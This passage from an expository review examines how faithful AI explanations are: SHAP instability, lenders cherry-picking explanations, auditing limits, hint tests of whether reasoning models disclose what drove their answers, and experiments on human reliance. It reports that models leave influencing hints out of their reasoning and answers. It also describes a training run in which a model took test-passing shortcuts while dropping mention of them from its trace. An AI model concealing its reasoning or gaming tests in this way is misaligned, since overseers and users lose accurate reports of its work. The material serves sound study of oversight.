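Hwang and colleagues kept the model, the applicant and the method the same, and reran SHAP with a new random sample of 100 people as reference data. For one applicant whom the model confidently refused, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan in the first run, and savings, the state of the checking account and credit history in the second. Such changes occurred on all four of their datasets and persisted when the model was confident. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work that found explanations more stable with 1,000 reference people than with 100, so a provider can reduce this variation by using more computation, but more computation does not settle which method or model to use.

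### The argument from opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot protect people in a dispute with the provider. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The provider and the recipient have opposed interests.
2. A complex model's decision has many equally defensible explanations.
3. The provider chooses which of them to give.
4. The recipient therefore has no grounds on which to contest the choice, and the provider can give the explanation that suits it best.

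Bordt and colleagues call a context adversarial when the parties' interests are opposed, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination. The bank knows that she may use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal anything awkward. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing from the explanation. The clearest case is developers debugging their own model, and a company building a skin cancer system with the doctors who will use it comes close. Multiple explanations help them, because each may expose a different fault that nobody gains by hiding. Bordt and colleagues observe that technical papers mostly assume a cooperative context, while legal debate is mostly about disputes.

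A loan officer does not clearly belong to either group. He and the bank both want loans that borrowers repay, but the company that sold the bank its software may prefer explanations that keep him confident in the software.

Which explanation is useful to the applicant depends on what she wants to do. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting the decision already made. Recourse assumes that the refusal was sound and the advice honest. It requires information about things she can change, such as her savings, whereas contesting the refusal requires information about things the bank had no right to consider, such as her race or gender, which she mostly cannot change. An explanation that gives her good advice can therefore leave out what she would need for a complaint.

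The premise that many explanations are equally defensible has drawn the most criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that common methods compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. On this view, a method is unstable only if it gives different answers with identical settings. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing inputs and treat combined effects, and offers a way to find groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

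Bordt and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that it supports their case. If an applicant asks why the bank refused her, and each method answers a slightly different version of that question, the bank can pick the version whose answer it likes. The reply seems right, but the ambiguity is limited to questions like hers, which have many defensible answers. If she asked whether this model would have approved her if her file said she was a man, there would be only one answer.

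Researchers worried about the provider's power to choose an explanation before anyone had measured that power. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) wrote that these two kinds of explanation give decision makers "unchecked power". Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton School about their research on insurance pricing, warn that companies can go beyond choosing and make explanation tools show harmless reasons while leaving the actual decisions largely the same.

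The conclusion follows if the applicant has only the explanation to go on. It is weaker if someone else sets the explanation method or if she can query the model herself.

### What practitioners do when explanations disagree

Data scientists often have to choose between conflicting explanations, without any wish to mislead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and said the prediction should be trusted only with the first explanation. This interviewee was judging whether the explanations were plausible, rather than whether they were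 faithful to the model.

Krishna and colleagues also compared six attribution methods on tables, text and images. The methods disagreed more on news text than on tables. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both methods' lists. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated whole regions of the picture as inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

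In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies saw conflicting explanations of a reoffending prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper appeared, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The samples are small, but the participants were trained in the methods, and a loan officer without that training is unlikely to do better.

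Relying on an explanation only when several methods agree may not be safer, because developers can produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train neural networks so that explanation methods agree more, and developers can adjust how much. Agreement produced this way is no evidence that the shared reasons are the right ones. Consistent results between runs don't show this either. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random reference people with a few representative ones, reruns varied less, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

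### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants could pool their letters from the bank, or give them to a journalist or regulator, to look for explanations that do not match the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases an auditor would need for this kind of check. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold within some region, such as an anchor covering applicants with low incomes and a recent default. The auditor sees the decision and explanation for each applicant in a random sample, but cannot query the model. She tries to estimate how many of the explanations fail too often within their regions.

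People can check a rule only against other applicants who fall in its region. If the region contains 5 percent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50. If it contains one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody else. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations that it misjudges at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that succeeds once the sample is large enough.

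The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of inputs d grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

The result is less discouraging for simple tables of data, where an audit may be feasible because rules can cover many people. The result does not apply to SHAP, which specifies no region. Even a successful audit would show only that the explanations match the decisions, since a carefully chosen true explanation would pass. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users cannot audit the explanations in complex cases and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

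If the problem is that a provider selects which explanations to show, more access helps an auditor less than one might expect. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define a cherry-picked explanation as one that would not rank first under the provider's real criterion. They then ask whether an auditor would notice if a provider hid every counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status.

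Whether an auditor can detect a provider's false claim about how it chooses explanations depends on the criterion the provider claims to use. In one test on census data, the provider shared the code and claimed to choose the counterfactual closest to the person's real data. The auditor recomputed ten cases and found explanations that were not the closest. When the provider instead claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the same ten cases, because many counterfactuals tied, but found eight in the first 100 cases.

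An auditor cannot rely on explanations looking worse when they have been selected to hide sensitive inputs. Hinns and colleagues made 100 paired comparisons between runs that could change any input and runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of hiding the sensitive inputs.

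### Ways to limit the provider's choice

A regulator or an industry body could fix the explanation method in advance, including its settings, its reference data and the starting numbers for its random steps. Hinns and colleagues recommend such shared standards for sectors such as banking. A bank bound by them could not try several explanations and keep the most flattering. It could still choose among similarly accurate models with different explanations, unless the standard also restricted the choice of model. A fixed method may also consistently miss what matters. If the rule is to report the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, an applicant will hear about her savings whenever that change is smaller, even if changing her gender would also have reversed the decision.

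Disclosure would leave the choice with the bank but make it visible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a reporting checklist, which would help a specialist see whether two explanations differ because of their settings. With the full code and settings, an auditor can confirm that the documented procedure produces the stated explanation. But Hinns and colleagues stress that the auditor cannot rule out that the bank tried other procedures first. For example, a bank could run 50 versions and accurately document only the last.

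An outside examiner with access to the model could detect explanations that have nothing to do with its decisions. If she could also read the source code and training data, she could check that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly. But Bordt and colleagues argue that she would still have no standard for judging one reasonable explanation more correct than another, and that she may lack the staff and money to examine a large system. They add that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the bank's explanations, because she can test the model's decisions directly.

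She could change the gender in a file and see whether the recommendation changes, or compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances. Huang and Hooker likewise advise companies to examine actual outputs for real groups of customers. Such tests do not depend on which reasons the bank prefers to give, so they are the best protection against a selective explanation. But changing the gender entry will not reveal that the model infers gender from other inputs, although comparing groups may. Testing only the software also does not show how the loan officer uses its recommendation, and a model that passes every test for discrimination can still be wrong about an individual applicant.

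Huang and Grote would let the applicant choose a limited number of counterfactuals to test, rather than leave the choice entirely to the bank. She could trigger a review by showing a serious possibility of error, without having to prove that the decision was wrong. The limit matters because discrimination can depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might refuse a Black woman and still refuse her if she were white or a man, but approve her if she were a white man. If each characteristic has one alternative, three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. An applicant allowed five tests would need a good idea of which combinations to try, and she would have to trust the bank to run them on the same model that refused her.

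## Tests of whether language models report what drove their answers

Researchers can test whether a language model reports what drove its answer by changing one thing in the prompt. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed.

### How a hint test works

The standard test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
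2. They ask the question again with a hint that favours one wrong answer, such as a sentence attributing that answer to a professor.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how many of the accounts in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, once without the hint and once with it. With the hint, 150 answers stay the same, 40 switch to the hinted option, and 10 switch to a different one. If the explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the professor, the rate is 25 percent. Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, although it covers only the influence they planted.

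Comparing the two runs gives evidence about what caused the answer that the account alone cannot provide. Some switches may still be accidental, because almost any change to a prompt can change a close decision. If 4 of the 40 switches had nothing to do with the professor, there was no influence for the model to report in those cases.

A bank could run the same test on a loan assistant by adding a branch manager's note, "I'd be inclined to refuse this one," to an applicant's file. Suppose the assistant changes its recommendation from approval to refusal and cites only two defaults and a low income. The loan officer can confirm both facts in the file, but the explanation is still unfaithful because the assistant recommended approval on the same facts without the note.

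Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested models trained to write long reasoning traces. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

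### Which hints go unmentioned

Young extended the test to 12 models from nine developers, all with weights that anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from graduate-level science. They answered first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to a wrong answer that a hint had suggested in words. Young left the sixth kind of hint out of the comparison because it only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and gave the models no text to mention. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer.

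| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Traces acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
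| Unauthorised access | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Over all five hints, the rate was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The two hints that models acknowledged least, an earlier answer and an expert's opinion, are also the most ordinary. A loan officer may ask about an applicant whom the assistant assessed last week, or say in the prompt which way he is leaning. The metadata hint is closer to an attack in which someone plants a sentence in a document the model will read. In about 30% of the cases where that hint worked, the judge found that the trace did not adequately acknowledge it.

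Model size explained almost none of the variation in these rates across the 12 models. Two models with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) each scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent, respectively. Young attributes the differences to training methods and model family, but the models differ in so many ways that the study cannot isolate a cause.

### What reaches the user

The officer may see only the final answer, not the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same models, searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer.

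| Where a hint-related word appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 93 percent of the traces contained such a word, but none of the 819 answers did. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest rate, with such a word appearing in the trace but not the answer in 19.6 percent of cases.

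The true gap may be smaller than these figures. The search words include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can easily appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. The prompt also told models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a reply of little more than a letter counted as leaving out the hint. Even so, a reader who had only the answers would have missed most of the evidence in the traces. Young suspects that models learn this pattern when training rewards depend only on the final answer, since a hint may help the model in its trace but look suspicious in its answer. The study did not test that idea.

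### Asking for disclosure

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to disclose what influenced it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When simply asked to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. This figure covers every trial with a hint, including the many in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it is not comparable with Young's. When the models were told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, the rate was 21.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

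Models directly told to check for hints and report them did so in all 1,969 trials. But when the questions contained no hint, Mehta still counted 68.2 percent of 220 trials as reporting one. In another experiment, the instruction cut the share of correct answers from 43.6 to 27.7 percent and raised the share of answers that matched the hint from 29.5 to 53.2 percent. Mehta suggests that drawing attention to a hint makes a model more likely to follow it.

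Some of the false reports may be counting errors. Mehta used an automated search that counted any response containing a word such as "hint" or "notice", so it could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint. Such errors would also make the perfect score less impressive. Mehta did not check the results by hand and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They answered yes in 99.4 percent of the ordinary trials, and Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the follow-up question mentions hints, and the original prompt is still in the conversation, so a yes shows only that the model can find the hint when asked, not that it used the hint and chose not to report it.

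### Changing the trace

Hint tests look for omissions in a model's account of its answer. Other researchers test whether the stated reasoning contributed to the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting reasoning traces short, inserting mistakes into them and paraphrasing them.

Suppose a loan assistant writes a five-sentence trace and then recommends refusal. In the cutting test, researchers cut the trace off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and ask for an immediate recommendation each time. If the recommendation is always refusal, the last four sentences may not have affected it. In the mistake test, they might change a debt ratio in the trace from 52 to 32 percent and let the model continue. If it still recommends refusal because the applicant's debts are too high, the model probably did not use the figure in the trace.

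Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of such changes varied widely between tasks. Young reports that Ye and colleagues found in 2026 that, after a point 70 to 85 percent of the way through a trace, further text has less and less influence on the answer. The end of a trace, where a reader would look for the decisive reasons, may therefore influence the answer least.

Neither result of a cutting test settles whether the account is faithful. A model might reach a refusal before it writes anything and then list the considerations its activations had used. Cutting the trace would change nothing, but the account would be accurate. Alternatively, the manager's note might lead the model to write a trace that dwells on the defaults, and the trace might then lead to the refusal. The trace would pass the test because changing it would change the recommendation, but it would leave out the manager's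 note, an omission that a hint test would catch.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, measured how well the cutting test picks out unfaithful traces. They ran it on five collections of traces already labelled faithful or unfaithful and averaged its accuracy on the two kinds, so guessing would score 50 percent. On traces from the model Qwen3, the cutting test scored from 50.5 percent on hard biology questions to 72.2 percent on questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model that judged the traces by reading them scored from 44.4 to 67.3 percent. Its poor results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Wang and colleagues' own method, which reads the model's activations, did better.

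It is also possible to intervene in the activations themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five small open models answer questions both directly and after writing a trace. A separate network translated the activations at the moment of answering into a set of concepts. The researchers then removed from the direct run every concept that was active in both runs, and measured the effect on the model's confidence in its answer:

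Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal)

A large Δp means that the answer depends on concepts the model also uses after writing its trace. Removing these shared concepts had a substantial effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost none. But some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the text of the trace, so a reader would not have learned of them. The study also leaves out questions on which writing a trace changed the model's answer, where the text may have mattered most.

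### What counts as a mention

All the rates from hint tests depend on someone, or some program, deciding whether an account mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases:

- A search for 38 text patterns counted 74.4 percent of the traces as acknowledging the hint.
- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the traces without a match, counted 82.6 percent.
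- Claude Sonnet 4 on its own counted 69.7 percent.

The methods disagreed most about traces involving the professor's opinion. The search with the vote counted 97.3 percent of them as acknowledging the opinion, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9 percent. In 883 cases only the search with the vote found an acknowledgment, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. For example, a trace might note the professor's opinion, work through the chemistry and arrive at the professor's wrong answer. The search would count this trace because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 might not, because it judged whether the trace relied on the professor, and this trace presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

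The choice of method can also change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by the search with the vote, but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so there is no independent standard for choosing between the methods, and Young does not say that any of them is correct.

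Rates from studies that used different judges are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's study, but 74.8 or 94.8 percent in Young's, depending on the method. The higher scores don't show that the model improved, since Young's hints were more explicit and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

The share of traces that failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer ranged from 17 percent by the most generous of the three counts to 30 percent by the strictest. Which count is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A loan officer who wants to know that a manager's note might have affected the advice needs only a mention of the note, because he can then set it aside and review the file again. Someone who wants to rely on the trace to explain why the model recommended refusal needs the stricter standard.

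### How much an incomplete trace can tell

One-line hints in exam questions are a narrow test of whether a model can accurately report what drove its advice on a complex matter. The hints in these studies always favour a wrong answer, and models may treat helpful influences differently. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Researchers also cannot plant a habit that a model acquired in training, such as marking down applications sent at three in the morning. They could test for that habit by varying the hour, but only if they already suspected that it mattered. There is some evidence that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues, also cited by Young, often found it in responses to ordinary prompts.

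The tests may also make traces look less useful than they are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a trace can be informative even when it is not faithful. A model can follow a hint that gives away the answer without writing about it, because there is nothing to work out. A plan with many steps is harder to carry out without writing it down, because the model may need the trace to keep track of intermediate results. Young's word counts offer some support for METR's argument, since 88 percent of the traces contained a word connected with the hint, compared with 33 percent of the answers.

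A trace that does not mention a hint can be evidence that the hint did not change the answer, but hint tests measure only part of what a reader needs to judge the strength of that evidence. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 loan files contain a note from the manager and the note changes the recommendation in 20 of them. If the traces acknowledge the note in 70 percent of those 20 cases, they omit it in 6. The officer also needs to know how often traces mention the note in the other 80 files, which a hint test does not count. If none do, the note changed the recommendation in 6 of the 86 files whose traces omit it, or 7 percent. If half mention the note and dismiss it, the figure is 6 of 46, or 13 percent. Both figures are below the 20 percent chance the officer would assume without reading the trace. With an acknowledgment rate of 25 percent, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance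 would fall only to 16 percent even if no other trace mentioned the note.

### When training penalises an admission

These rates can change with further training. For *Gemini 4 Argon*, its safety report on the model of that name, Google analysed a training run in which the grader could see a model's reasoning trace as well as its solutions, and tracked how often the model took shortcuts and mentioned them. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

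Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the traces, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the shortcuts themselves also became 26 percent more common, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while anyone who monitored only the traces would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

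An example with invented figures shows how rewards can lead to this. Suppose a program earns one point if it passes its tests. Honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time, and shortcuts pass 90 percent of the time. The developers deduct half a point whenever the trace shows a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.4 |
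| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

Training reinforces whatever scores best, which in this case is taking the shortcut without mentioning it in the trace. The model doesn't need to intend to hide anything, because the weight updates favour traces that avoid the penalty. The penalty would discourage the shortcut itself only if the grader could detect it in the program. Rewarding traces for looking careful has a similar effect, since a plausible trace can earn the reward without being faithful.

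Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader no longer had access to the trace. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that grading the trace caused the decline. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A trace can be unfaithful even when training does not grade it. Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned those hints less than 2 percent of the time. Grading the trace adds another reason why it may not match what drove the answer. A supplier that trained a loan assistant to give reasons that officers rate highly could make those reasons less faithful without meaning to deceive anyone.

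## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Hint tests compare an explanation with what drove the model's answer, but they do not show what a loan officer would do after reading it. To study this, researchers give people a series of decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong, and show an explanation to only some of the participants. In the experiments below, the explanations are honest attempts to account for the system's advice, even when researchers pick cases it gets wrong or deliberately use a faulty system.

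### Explanations that raised acceptance

By 2021, many studies had reported that people decide better when a system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the system was more accurate alone than when a person used its advice. In one of them, people working alone judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51.1 percent accuracy, the system reached 87.0 percent, and people with the system's help reached 74.6 percent. When a system is that much more accurate than people working alone, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the advice.

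Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). The system was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. In some conditions, participants saw the system's recommendation and confidence. In others, they also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or short written reasons for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants.

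On the beer reviews, people were right 89 percent of the time when they saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words behind the recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when they also gave the case for a second answer. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the averages.

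The book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5 points when the system was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the system got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the system less.

### How to measure reliance

These opposite effects are the reason for measuring agreement with right advice and error recovery separately. If p is the share of advice that is right, a is how often people accept right advice, and r is error recovery, then

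accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a bank's system is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, the loan officer accepts 70 of the right recommendations and overturns 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so he makes 78 correct decisions. With explanations, he accepts 76 of the right ones but overturns only 4 of the wrong ones. He now makes 80 correct decisions, but his error recovery has halved, from 40 to 20 percent. The more accurate the system, the less a change in error recovery affects his overall accuracy. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, a fall in error recovery from 40 percent to zero lowers his accuracy by only 2 points.

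An experiment that uses only correct advice cannot show whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, according to its limitations section. A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading anything would have got every case right.

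Agreement can also overstate reliance, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, addressed this by recording participants' answers before showing them the advice. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw a recommendation that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then gave a final answer. When the recommendation contradicted their first answer, they switched to it 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. The gap between these rates measures how well they told good advice from bad. However, recording a first answer may itself change how people use the advice. Participants who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up.

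Error recovery is also a limited measure because it depends on how hard the task is and how many options there are. Researchers can use it to compare kinds of explanation on the same cases, but a rate from a puzzle with eight options is weak evidence about loan decisions.

Asking people how much they trust the system or how useful they find its explanations is easier than testing their decisions, but their answers can differ from what they do. In Bansal and colleagues' logic task, 63 percent of those who saw one kind of expert explanation called the assistance helpful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only the system's confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Even if people reported their trust accurately, a single number could not show whether they trust the system in the right cases.

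### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students, who were paid for each correct answer. The first separated the effect of the advice from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students each worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing which of eight panels completed a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the system's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either a short text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the picture that most affected a different model's answer.

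| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the system's answer significantly raised students' accuracy, and the explanation did not change it further. Their confidence rose significantly only after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether explanations helped students when the system was wrong. In the trials they analysed, students were right 33.7 percent of the time in these cases, both before and after the explanation. When the system was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent. The difference between these two changes was not significant, but an experiment with 27 people could miss a moderate effect.

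The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students on ten hard puzzles each. One group worked alone and was right 24.6 percent of the time. The other four saw the system's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answer, while the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the system gave each option. Their accuracy ranged from 53.5 to 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among the four.

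Error recovery was 16.2 percent with written explanations and 37.5 percent with probabilities, while agreement with right answers was 84.2 percent and 75.8 percent, respectively. This looks like the pattern in Bansal and colleagues' results, where explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. But neither measure differed significantly across the four groups (p = 0.055 for error recovery and 0.210 for agreement). Cohen and colleagues also chose the puzzles separately for each condition, and the written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, so the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

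They then calculated what would have happened if the system had decided some of the puzzles itself. Their rule took the system's answer whenever its first choice was more than 10 percentage points more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. For the group that saw probabilities, this rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent but cut error recovery from 37.5 to 31.2 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that fewer of the system's mistakes were corrected.

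The third experiment produced the best result for explanations. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT logic questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that this advice was also right six times out of ten.

| What students saw | Agreement with right advice | Error recovery | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
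| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

ChatGPT-5's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than every other kind of support, and only the students who saw them did better than ChatGPT-5 alone. By the formula above, 16 of the 24 points they gained over the answer-only group came from accepting more right answers, and 8 came from correcting more wrong ones. These students still left more than half of ChatGPT-5's mistakes uncorrected.

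The evidence on error recovery is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report that error recovery differed significantly across the four groups, but they print the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a copying mistake. They also report no separate test of whether ChatGPT-5's explanations improved error recovery compared with the answer alone. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups that rated it, despite the large differences in accuracy.

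Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped with logic questions and not with puzzles because a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas puzzle solvers have to translate the words back into shapes. But Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found no gain from expert explanations, so the kind of problem cannot be the whole reason. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain the best answer. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so a student who received a wrong recommendation could also read a comment on the right answer. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the problem type, the instructions and the model.

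### More persuasive wording

If explanations work by persuading people, stronger wording should increase reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online, 40 in each of eight groups. Participants used a short table of facts to make predictions. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone also saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the instructions. For each task, one group saw no explanation, and the other three saw one in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive wording.

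Marusich and colleagues found that accuracy did not change significantly as the wording became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though they had expected it to fall. Compared with the prediction alone, only neutral explanations significantly increased reliance, which they had expected to rise steadily with persuasiveness. The increase with somewhat persuasive wording was not significant, and extremely persuasive wording had even less effect, perhaps because participants did not find it convincing.

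In an unplanned analysis, they then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to spot mistakes. People who also saw explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. This explains how reliance could rise without a visible gain in accuracy. For example, if a system is right 70 percent of the time and explanations make people follow it 5 percentage points more often in all cases, their accuracy rises by 3.5 points from the right predictions and falls by 1.5 points from the wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss the net gain of 2 points.

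The explanations mostly interpreted facts that participants already had. For example, GPT-4o based its explanation on a student's absences and weekly study time, which were also in the table. A participant could confirm these facts and still have no better idea of whether the student would pass.

### Clinicians and faulty systems

Expertise only partly protects doctors from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

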